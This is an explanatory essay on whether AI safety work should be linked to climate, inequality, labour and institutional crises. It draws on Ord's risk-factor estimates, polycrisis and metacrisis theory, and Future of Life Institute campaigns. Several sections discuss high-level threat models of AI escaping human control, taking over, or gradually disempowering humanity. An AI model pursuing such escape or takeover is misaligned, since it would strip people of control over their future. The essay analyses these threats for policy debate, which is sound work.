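# Should AI safety work be kept separate from wider social and ecological problems, or linked to them?

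## What it means to couple or decouple AI safety work

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that people disagree about what counts as "what we want", since stated preferences, interests and values can conflict, as can the wishes of one person and those of a whole society.

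Part of the field works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how such a catastrophe might come about. Seven accepted, to some degree, a scenario in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control from people, and two rejected it. Some put more weight on instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The sample was small, and everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI seriously, so the counts are a poor guide to views across the field. The disagreement still matters, because someone who fears a sudden takeover has less reason to treat inequality as a safety problem than someone who fears a slow collapse.

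People who want to prevent such a catastrophe must decide how closely to tie that work to climate change, inequality, labour conflict, failing institutions and other crises. Decoupling means treating AI safety as a separate problem in research, messages, alliances or funding. Coupling means linking it to other social or ecological problems in any of these areas.

In 2026 the choice involves large sums of money and unusual alliances. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, has begun an advertising campaign that will cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). In March it joined trade unions, Christian groups and conservative broadcasters in a declaration on AI.

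The word "decoupling" has two other meanings that can cause confusion. Cognitive decoupling is the habit of judging a claim apart from its context, such as who makes it and who gains from it. A person can assess the argument that AI could take over this way and still think that safety groups should march with unions. Economists and climate researchers use "decoupling" to describe an economy that grows while its emissions fall or grow more slowly. Environmental campaigners will probably think of this meaning first.

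### Causal links and choices

Arguments about coupling often fail to separate a fact from a decision. The fact is a causal link, in which one problem makes another more or less likely. If rivalry between great powers pushes governments to deploy inadequately tested AI systems, that rivalry is an existential risk factor, a condition that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe itself. Existential risk can also build up through many smaller harms rather than one decisive event, which is called accumulative risk. Some claims are broader, such as that crises in different global systems interact and worsen one another (a polycrisis), or that the main crises share structural and cultural causes (the metacrisis). David Krueger, an AI researcher whom McLean interviewed, came close to claiming a common cause. He called humanity's failure to solve global coordination problems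 the underlying issue, and cited climate change as a parallel, where 40 or 50 years of scientific consensus have not led to effective joint action.

Even if Krueger is right, a safety group would not have to campaign on climate change, because a link between two problems does not determine who should work on them or how. Smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects, yet it makes sense for one group to remove asbestos from buildings and another to tax cigarettes. Conversely, a union that wants protection for actors' voices and a group that fears a runaway AI system can back the same bill even if neither problem affects the other.

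People choose between coupling and decoupling at four levels:

- What to research. A decoupled project might look for signs of deception inside a model and nothing else; a coupled one might ask how AI and unemployment together strain a democracy. Targeted interventions act on one specific risk, while broad interventions improve general conditions such as institutions or cooperation.
- What to say in public. Much of this comes down to the frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, water use or extinction.
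- Whom to ally with and what to demand. Issue linkage joins separate issues in one bargain, bill or campaign so that progress on one depends on another. Sometimes a shared word or demand holds an alliance together although its members understand it differently, which makes it a conflationary alliance.
- What to fund. Worldview diversification means dividing a funder's budget among several plausible outlooks instead of giving it all to the likeliest one.

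A statement can mention other problems without coupling AI safety to them. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). The comparison showed how large the signatories thought the danger was, but they proposed no joint work on the three problems.

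In practice, AI safety work can also be coupled to wider problems at one level and decoupled at another. Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which has hosted a postdoctoral researcher on a fellowship reserved for AI existential safety. Russell has also personally signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the March document, alongside the president of the American Federation of Teachers and the television host Glenn Beck. Signing it did not require any change to the centre's research.

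### One organisation at four levels

That fellowship comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has made a different choice at each level.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* decouple AI safety work from wider social problems. They pay fellows $80,000 a year for work that analyses how AI could cause an existential catastrophe or that could help to reduce the risk to extremely low levels. Interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of a model, qualifies insofar as it helps to predict such catastrophes. The institute describes work on preventing self-driving cars from crashing, or on stopping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, as valuable but outside the programme's scope unless the researcher shows that it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. The institute is not taking applications in autumn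 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has not said what might change.

The Future of Life Institute has publicly coupled AI to other problems, though not always the same ones. In February 2024 it and The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, published the *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*. They named climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI together, and asked for money for clean energy, new arms control talks, a pandemic treaty and global governance of AI. By 2026, in Hardin's announcement, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke of harm to children, lost jobs and power in the hands of a few billionaires, but not of climate.

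The same pattern holds for allies and demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* contains 33 principles. Seven come under the heading of keeping humans in charge, including a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others concern monopolies, chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, labels for AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives. None concerns energy, water or climate, even though the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and the Arizona Green Party signed. The coalition therefore couples AI safety to labour, family life and corporate power, but not to ecology.

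The Future of Life Institute funds both coupled and decoupled work. Besides the fellowships, it has paid for efforts to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece and to organise parents, through its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* programme. In July 2024 it announced 16 research grants in two tracks, one of which was for research on how AI may affect the United Nations goals on poverty, health, energy and climate (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The 16 grants totalled $240,000, which would cover the stipends of three postdoctoral fellows for a year.

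Outsiders can't easily tell whether the institute planned this division or arrived at it piece by piece. Either way, asking whether the institute "couples" its AI safety work is useful only if one specifies at which level and to what.

### How the dispute arose

The dispute behind these choices began among people who study AI, some worried about future systems and others about existing ones. Most of it concerned harms from AI itself, so it is only indirectly relevant to climate change and other crises outside AI.

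In October 2016, Baum (2016) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in the AI community disliked the new attention to superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called it a distraction from the real problems with AI at the time. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called these factions "presentist" and "futurist" and proposed to reconcile them through their mutual interest in AI.

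Several scholars then tried to close the gap. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of issues have many connections and that each side needs the other. Policies and research directions chosen now could shape long-term outcomes, and people working on privacy or biased algorithms could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) criticized the vocabulary. "Long-term" sometimes describes how capable a system is and sometimes how far off its effects are, and anyone who merges the two meanings will overlook the lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked for less agreement than either earlier paper. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a particular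 policy while keeping their different reasons for it. In the terms used above, this couples the demands but not the research agendas.

The dispute moved beyond scholarly proposals and reached a far wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, for at least six months. Its reasons were mixed: propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. The first work in the letter's notes was a 2021 paper, commonly called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models.

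The researchers who wrote that paper replied on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR (2023)). They accused the letter's backers of fearmongering and hype, and of ignoring every harm that AI companies were already causing. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The claim that the letter ignored all of these harms was too strong, because the letter raised the problem of propaganda and asked for watermarks on synthetic media, a measure the reply also endorsed. But the critics were right that the letter did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

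A longer list of harms would probably not have satisfied the critics, however. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it credits software with agency and so draws attention away from the companies that build it. They wanted those companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, but the institute's main demand concerned systems that did not yet exist. The critics judged the institute by that demand, which was coupled to present harms far less than its message was.

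Others were less hostile to the letter's concerns. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, accepted that misinformation, effects on labour and safety were real risks, but not in the form the letter implied. After the extinction statement two months later, an article in Scientific American called wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft the real threat from AI. Some people tried to reconcile the two sides that year. VentureBeat reported that DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru, and researchers from Google DeepMind were among the signatories of a new statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared the statement and cited her policy working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention.

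Bristow and colleagues, in a paper published in late 2023 and revised the following year, make the fullest attempt to reconcile the two camps. They treat "Ethics" and "Alignment" as stereotypes that fit few real people. They trace many of the disputes, including those over urgency and how to divide resources, to a disagreement about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. They also find much common ground, such as distrust of technology companies' commitment to responsibility and support for many of the same regulations, and they infer from it that progress for one camp is probably progress for the other. That may be so, but they do not measure it, and agreement on regulation does not show that a fix for biased lending software would help to control a much more capable system. One of their practical suggestions, that a single institution give different concerns to different teams,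 avoids this problem. It would couple the organisation while leaving the daily work decoupled.

By March 2024, the argument had turned to what the word "safety" should cover. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that the mandate of the US government's new AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for well over a decade, wanted separate names for separate projects. Aguirre advised people to name the specific harm that worried them, such as deepfakes. Two years later, his institute was campaigning on children, jobs and superintelligence at once. That campaign is compatible with his advice because the "pro-human" declaration gives each harm its own principle, although "pro-human" is also a broad label.

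Part of the 2024 quarrel was over history. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade only a small group had used the term "AI safety", and had meant catastrophe by it. Nelson told him that work on safe algorithms had always taken a broad view, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give Nelson some support. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an everyday engineering problem. But their search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning. They also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and covered unreviewed preprints only in part. The review is good evidence that plenty of research fits the broad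 meaning of "safety", but weaker evidence about what people meant when they used the word.

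## How other crises raise or lower the risk from AI

A causal link between two problems can be real but too weak to affect where anyone should work. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to measure such links in his book *The Precipice* (2020). People who study existential risk usually divide it by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. Ord added a second method from public health, where researchers count the deaths from cancer and heart disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

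### What a risk factor contributes

Ord asks the same question about conditions such as great-power tension. For a factor F,

contribution of F = P(existential catastrophe | F at its present level) − P(existential catastrophe | F at its lowest achievable level)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The second probability is best read as describing a world in which someone has lowered F and left everything else alone. A world in which tension is low because one of the great powers has collapsed would be a poor guide to it.

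In an early 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord roughly estimated total existential risk over the next century at one in six. He guessed that removing any chance of a great-power war would cut that risk by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. He thinks the risk from asteroids is far below 1%. On those numbers, someone who eases tension between China and America, without appearing to work on existential risk, may do more to reduce it than someone who tracks asteroids.

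A funder also needs to know how far money would shift a factor, because one that contributes a lot to existential risk is not always a good one to work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total existential risk is 10% at the present level of great-power tension and would be 7% at the lowest achievable level. Tension then contributes 3 percentage points, though no realistic programme could remove all 3. If $100 million spent on diplomacy moved tension 1% of the way to its minimum, and risk fell in proportion, the money would remove 0.03 points. Now suppose that 5 of the original 10 points come from AI systems escaping human control, and that the same $100 million spent on technical safety work would cut that part by 2%. That would remove 0.1 points, more than three times as much. Diplomacy would have to move tension about 3.3% of the way to its minimum to match it. The example does not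 show whether broad programmes usually achieve less per dollar than targeted ones.

The contributions of different factors also overlap, so one can't add them up. In the invented example, all 3 points might come from accidents with AI systems that rival governments rushed into service. Better alignment methods would prevent some of those accidents, leaving fewer for diplomacy to prevent. But diplomacy could also make the technical work more valuable, if calmer governments were more willing to adopt the new methods.

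Ord himself called the idea of risk factors dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that people who care about existential risk become too insular without it, but he feared that it might lead them to drift into generic work on things everyone already regards as important, such as better education, and neglect specific risks that hardly anyone works on. Almost any good cause involves a risk factor or its opposite (a "security factor") if one follows its effects far enough.

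Some conditions also raise risk at some levels and lower it at others, as Ord acknowledges. He lists global economic stagnation among the stresses on humanity that probably raise existential risk. But long stagnation could also deprive AI developers of capital and give safety researchers more time. Anyone who cites a crisis as a reason to link AI safety to wider problems first has to show that the crisis makes AI more dangerous on balance.

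### How one crisis sets off another

Ord's formula treats each factor as something that can be changed without affecting the others. Researchers who study the polycrisis think this misses much of the danger, because crises set each other off. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes how a slow stress, such as a warming climate or widening inequality, weakens a system over years. Then a trigger, such as a war or a bank failure, pushes the system out of its stable state, often within days or weeks. The same trigger would do much less damage to a system with more slack.

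A crisis can spread between systems because they are connected. One stress may weaken several systems at once, a crisis in one system may cause a crisis in another, or two crises may keep making each other worse.

*Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper on AI and planetary systems, gives a small example. Warming seas change which animals eat which, and jellyfish multiply and clog the cooling intakes of coastal power stations, which have to shut down. The warming is the stress, the jellyfish bloom is the trigger, and the cooling water links the ocean to the electricity grid.

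In this model, job losses from automation could be a slow stress, and a major accident with an AI system could be a trigger. AI could also create new links between systems. Pérez-Ortiz warns that if many services depend on the same models and data, a local failure can cascade through all of them. Crises can interact in these ways without sharing a root cause.

The model does not include probabilities, though, and Ord doubts that combined disasters add much to total risk. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Polycrisis researchers can fairly reply that such events are not independent, but even if the first made the second ten times as likely, the chance of both would be only 1 in 1,000. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had struggled to make such combinations add up to a large risk, but that few people had tried, and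 he invited others to come up with the scariest cases they could.

### An early map

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) drew one of the early diagrams of these connections in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. It starts with AI systems that already exist or that developers have a clear path to building. Arrows lead from these systems to their effects on relations between states, companies and citizens, on cybersecurity and on the information people receive. Further arrows lead from those effects to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned artificial general intelligence (an AI system with broadly human-level abilities and the wrong goals). For example, recommendation algorithms may spread falsehoods about vaccines and so weaken the response to a pandemic.

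The map is useful because it shows each supposed link separately, so critics can challenge them one by one. The links are hypotheses, and the map assigns them no probabilities. By design, it also omits most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so it can't be used to work out AI's net effect on that risk.

Most of the arrows also lead from AI to some other catastrophe, so they don't show whether other crises make AI more dangerous. The main path to unaligned AI runs through an arms race, in which states or companies cut corners on safety to get ahead. A second, indirect path is distraction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that an urgent contest or crisis diverts attention from slower dangers, and cite warnings that COVID-19 diverted it from climate change and nuclear proliferation. By the same reasoning, a run of other emergencies could leave governments with little time for AI.

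The case for linking AI safety work to wider problems also needs some evidence of how much each of these mechanisms adds to the risk from AI, and that evidence is much harder to find.

### War and racing

Of the proposed pathways, the one from great-power rivalry to hasty AI deployment has the best evidence. One precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built missile submarines and intercontinental missiles out of fear of each other, and came close to launching nuclear weapons by accident several times.

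*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, published under the pseudonym poppinfresh (2022), estimated the size of the danger by breaking it into steps and putting a probability on each. Most of the work took place at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, and drew on interviews with about 20 experts. The paper put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at 35%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe due to such a war at 1% to 2%.

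More than 99% of that risk came from weapons that nobody has invented yet. poppinfresh thought it more likely than not that such weapons would appear. If war broke out, poppinfresh put the chance that someone would deploy them at 30% to 70%, and the chance that deployment would then cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5% to 25%. Even with the chance of invention fixed at 50%, multiplying the low ends gives less than 0.1% and multiplying the high ends gives almost 9%, so the estimate of 1% to 2% is much less precise than it looks. It is also not an estimate of AI risk, since the future weapons might be biological or of some unknown kind. poppinfresh named AI's share of the danger as a key open question.

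The model also leaves out the pathway that matters most for AI safety, in which tension raises risk without any war. poppinfresh considered estimating this effect but gave up because even its direction was unclear. Tension makes treaties harder to reach and speeds up military technology, but it might also encourage countries to build better defences and to adopt different policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a war there would probably slow AI development for years, while doing terrible harm.

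poppinfresh noted that the total lines up nicely with Ord's. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ord's guess relied on the benefits of greater cooperation, which the model omits. Two people reached a similar number by counting different things.

In 2022 poppinfresh also doubted that military AI had become an arms race, citing an estimate that AI research and development took about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. That figure is too old to settle whether there is an arms race now. It also covers only military spending, and companies can race each other without military involvement. So there is fairly good evidence that rivalry encourages haste, but poor evidence on how much it adds to AI risk. Safety researchers still have a reasonable case for studying relations between the United States and China.

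### Weak institutions

Weak institutions could raise AI risk by failing to notice that a system is dangerous, to make a rule about it, or to enforce that rule against companies that would rather continue. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that political polarisation makes legislators less willing to compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on any serious danger.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give some examples of institutions under strain. When Australia proposed in 2021 that Facebook and Google should pay for news, Facebook restricted news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides eventually reached an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also repeat Ord's observation that the convention banning biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than the average McDonald's restaurant.

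These examples make it plausible that a weak government would struggle to control a powerful AI developer. They give much less reason to think that better government in general would help. "Institutions" covers everything from village courts to the UN Security Council, and most improvements to them would never affect an AI laboratory. A capable state could also use its strength to build dangerous systems faster, or to watch its citizens more closely. There is moderate evidence for the narrow claim that AI regulators need staff, money and legal powers, but only weak evidence that healthier democracy in general would noticeably lower AI risk. A safety group could act on the narrow claim without also working on polarisation or electoral reform.

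### Inequality and concentrated power

Arguments about inequality often conflate the claim that AI will make a few people or companies much more powerful with the claim that existing inequality makes an AI catastrophe more likely. Most of the available evidence is about the first claim.

Surveillance is the clearest case. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research that found AI surveillance spreading in both democracies and autocracies, faster and to more countries than experts had generally understood. In the United States, more than 2,000 police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business. If such tools helped a repressive government make its rule permanent and worldwide, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. But doorbell surveillance falls far short of what would make a government impossible to remove. poppinfresh put the chance of a permanent worldwide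 tyranny after a great-power war at about 1 in 10,000.

Reducing inequality could plausibly lower the risk of an AI takeover. If a handful of executives and investors get most of the profit from AI while everyone else bears the risk, the people who decide how fast to develop it will accept more danger than the public would. But having fewer developers could also lower the risk, because governments could inspect two large firms more easily than 50 small ones, and two firms could more easily agree to slow down. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. There are plenty of other reasons to reduce inequality, but the claim that doing so would prevent an AI takeover has been argued for, not tested.

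### Climate damage

Climate change is the hardest case for linking AI safety to ecology. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord guessed that climate change as a risk factor contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, including its effect on every other risk, not just AI. He expected most of the effect to come through politics, since governments have a limited capacity for cooperation and climate change uses up some of it. Climate change also occupies people who could otherwise spend their careers on other problems.

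This suggests that extreme disasters may matter less for AI risk than ordinary strain. Ord sketched an example in which extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make a natural pandemic ten times as likely to end humanity. He put the original risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so the possibility of extreme warming would add less than 0.005 percentage points. He also suggested that even a middling degree of climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risk from AI by a tenth. He put that risk at 1 in 10 over the century. If climate change does raise it by a tenth, it accounts for about 0.9 of those 10 percentage points, roughly 200 times as much as in the pandemic example, because the risk from AI is so much larger to begin with.

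The "tenth" is not based on data. Ord described it as sketching out some combinations of numbers, and said he found it hard to see how it would really work. He also noted that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much larger danger than he does, mainly because of its indirect effects and the possibility that civilisation collapses. They may be right, but a collapsed society would struggle to run the chip factories and data centres that advanced AI requires, so a higher climate risk does not necessarily mean a higher risk from AI.

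Four years later, Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that climate risk was falling while the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Climate risk looked lower partly because scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which Ord noted makes extreme warming less likely. This matters less for AI, because the political strain he had described comes from moderate warming, which remains likely.

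Of the four pathways, climate damage therefore has the weakest evidence for an effect on AI risk. Climate work has ample justification of its own, but a safety organisation would need a reason other than reducing AI risk to take it up, such as the allies or public attention it might gain.

### When social erosion is part of AI risk

Some researchers think social problems caused by AI could themselves amount to a catastrophe, rather than only making one more or less likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk and describes how it could happen without a takeover by a superintelligent system. In her scenario, AI causes manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption, which interact and weaken a society's ability to recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible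 collapse.

This resembles the polycrisis model, in which slow stresses build until a trigger sets off a crisis, but here AI causes many of the stresses. If this is right, work on manipulation by chatbots would count as AI safety work even under a definition limited to existential risk.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe slowly, without a final shock. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, those institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes. Each step towards relying on AI may look sensible to the people who take it, because a company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not,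 and a government that lets its economy fall behind loses influence.

The separate losses could then reinforce one another. People who no longer earn much have less money to influence politics, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less need to protect those people. Humans could eventually lose the ability to change course, even if no AI system ever plotted against them. Aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners would still be competing.

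States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since some of them have been able to ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway has avoided this, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. One objection to the scenario is that AI advisers that really served people could warn them that they were losing control and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that a warning is of little use to a country that would lose too much by slowing down alone, but nobody knows how strong the pressure to keep up would be. Both accounts rest mainly on reasoning about incentives, since no society has yet handed over most of its economy to machines.

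Neither idea was entirely new. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from Ord's book that mentions a slow slide into a future controlled by AI as one of several dangers, although Ord thought a system seizing control was more plausible. More recently, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as different endpoints, and counts the probability of gradual disempowerment without a sudden catastrophe separately.

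That separation matters for Ord's formula. An estimate of how weak institutions affect the chance of a sudden takeover would leave out their effect on gradual disempowerment. Including gradual disempowerment creates a different problem, because the decay of institutions is then both a cause of the catastrophe and part of it. Setting institutional weakness to its lowest achievable level would partly assume that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

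The ideas of accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment strengthen the case for including labour, democracy and corporate power in AI safety research, but they add little to the case for including ecology. A river that dries up for reasons unrelated to AI may weaken a society and make any collapse more likely, but it is an outside risk factor, and the size of such factors' effects is uncertain.

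### What AI does to the climate

People who want to link AI safety to environmental work often cite data centres' electricity use. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of about 17%. It projects that they will use about 945 in 2030, more than twice the 2024 figure. These totals include ordinary computing such as email and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

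AI can also add to emissions outside the data centre. Pérez-Ortiz cites research on self-driving cars, whose operating emissions are 21% lower on average because they drive more efficiently. But they also make travel easier, so people travel more. Over the full life cycle, including manufacturing and the extra trips, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than electric cars with human drivers.

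All of this is evidence that AI affects the climate, which gives environmental groups a good reason to care about AI. But it does not show that cutting emissions would make AI safer. For that, AI's share of emissions would have to add noticeably to warming, the warming would have to strain relations between governments, and the strain would have to make them more careless with AI. Each step makes the effect smaller, and Ord could only guess at the last two.

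Some climate policies might affect AI risk more directly, by changing how much electricity developers can get. A limit on power for new data centres would cut emissions and might slow the training of more capable systems. Building more solar and nuclear plants would also cut emissions if they replaced coal and gas, but it could let developers expand faster. Two policies equally good for the climate could therefore have opposite effects on the risk from AI.

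## The claim that AI risk and ecological crisis share one root

The central idea of metacrisis theory is that the same forces cause both AI risk and ecological crisis. If that is true, removing those forces would help with both problems, even if neither has much effect on the other. Weak evidence that climate damage makes AI more dangerous therefore doesn't count against the theory, which is the strongest theoretical case for linking AI safety to ecology.

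The best-known advocate of this claim is Daniel Schmachtenberger, who has explained it mostly in long video interviews. He works on the Consilience Project, a publishing project whose *About the Project* page presents the idea as a "unified theory for making sense of the world as it is now".

### Races that nobody wants

Suppose two AI companies would both rather spend another year on testing. If only one does, it loses its customers to the other, so both release early. Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) calls such situations multipolar traps. When people compete for one thing, those who give up some other value to get more of it have an advantage, and eventually everyone gives up that value. "Moloch", a god to whom ancient peoples supposedly sacrificed children, has become a common name for the force behind these traps. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination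 hold the traps in check, but Alexander expected technology to weaken all three.

Schmachtenberger finds the same pattern throughout history. In a 2023 episode of Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, he imagined a people who revere the buffalo and so refuse to castrate one and whip it to pull a plough. Their neighbours adopt the plough, grow more food, raise more children and survive the bad winters, so anyone who wants to compete has to plough too. Schmachtenberger thinks technology companies face similar pressure, and that the boldest can then spend their early revenue on lobbying.

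In *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement from Civilization Emerging, Schmachtenberger traces every human-caused existential risk to two "generator functions", processes that keep producing new dangers. One is rivalry, which becomes more destructive as technology becomes more powerful. The other is people's habit of building fragile systems that use up the living world they depend on. For example, an industrial economy takes materials from one place and leaves waste in another, rather than reusing them as a forest does when its dead leaves return to the soil.

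He gave Hagens a more general cause, which is that people are very good at achieving narrow goals but poor at choosing goals that include everything important. Even without greed, an agency that must feed as many people as possible to keep its budget may back fertilisers and pesticides that damage soil and create dead zones in the sea. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) uses artificial fertiliser as its main example of an invention that did what people wanted but also caused widespread harm.

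AI researchers fear a machine that pursues a narrow goal very capably and destroys whatever the goal leaves out. Schmachtenberger thinks that markets and competing states already behave like such a machine, with human minds as its processors, and that civilisation is in this sense misaligned. Hagens calls the growth-driven world economy a superorganism, and in The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) he described AI as its new "cognitive layer", added to muscles that run on fossil fuel. If AI makes mining cheaper, for example, companies will mine deposits that were previously unprofitable. An AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly could therefore still speed up ecological damage.

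### Two bad futures and the "third attractor"

In the study of complex systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In Rebel Wisdom's two-part interview *In Search of the Third Attractor*, Schmachtenberger describes two likely attractors for civilisation. In one, nobody solves the coordination problems, and war, ecological collapse or unaligned AI brings civilisation down. In the other, governments build oppressive systems of control to prevent this.

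Preventing one of these futures tends to make the other more likely. A government able to stop every laboratory on Earth from making a dangerous virus or AI system would also have enough power to oppress everyone, and nobody could remove it if it became corrupt. But if power stays dispersed, the races continue. Schmachtenberger wants a "third attractor", a way for very large numbers of people to make joint decisions that bind everyone, with checks on whoever carries them out. He expects computers to help run it, much as the printing press helped make modern democracy possible.

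Jonah Wilberg, who is sympathetic to these ideas, has tried to make them more concrete in a talk (Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*) and at greater length in a forum post, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*. A third attractor would make companies pay for the harm they do to others. It would also improve democratic decisions through methods such as alternative electoral systems, AI tools that help people find agreement, and digital democracy of the kind Taiwan has experimented with. Wilberg adds that the third attractor must be reachable through realistic changes to the present system, because otherwise it is only a utopia.

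The theory supports coupling AI safety to ecology only if all of the following are true:

1. AI risk, ecological damage and the other main crises have a common generator.
2. Fixing one crisis leaves the generator to produce others.
3. People can change the generator before one of the crises becomes a catastrophe.
4. AI safety researchers can help to change it, and would do more good that way than by working on AI alone.

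### Is there one generator?

Wilberg's own analysis of the 14 examples in *Meditations on Moloch* is some of the strongest evidence against a single root. He found three distinct dynamics, none of them common to every example: incentives that reward harmful behaviour, races in which everyone must keep up, and selection that eliminates whoever does not compete. Some examples combine all three, and he prefers to think of Moloch as one system that contains them, but each mechanism may still need its own remedy.

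Schmachtenberger's own account of the root also varies. He names rivalry, fragile systems and narrow goals, and by the end of his conversation with Hagens he traces them all to a habit of perceiving parts instead of wholes, an idea he took from the physicist David Bohm. These causes need different remedies, so a safety group that accepted the whole theory would still not know where to start. A treaty might restrain rivals, but it would not help the hunger agency, which has no rival and needs better measures of success.

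He blames more than capitalism, noting that communist and feudal societies also damaged nature in pursuit of narrow goals. The Soviet Union's draining of the Aral Sea to grow cotton supports his point. But if every large society has this flaw, researchers have no large society without it for comparison.

Overfishing and an AI race can have the same incentive structure without sharing a cause, just as malaria and flu both cause fever but need different drugs. A catch limit in the North Sea, for example, does not change AI companies' incentives. A change that lowered several risks together would be good evidence of a common root.

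The end of the Cold War was a rough test of this claim. As rivalry between the superpowers eased, the number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, while carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. Defenders could correctly answer that economic competition continued, but they would then need to show that easing it reduces both kinds of harm.

Schmachtenberger names some causes specific enough to test. He blames company directors' duty to maximise profit, and laws that protect them from personal liability for the damage their companies do. If a country made directors liable, and its companies then polluted less and also tested their AI systems more carefully, that would support the claim that AI risk and ecological crisis share a root. If only pollution fell, the resemblance between the two problems would look superficial. Evidence that narrow fixes regularly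 push a similar amount of harm somewhere else would also support the claim.

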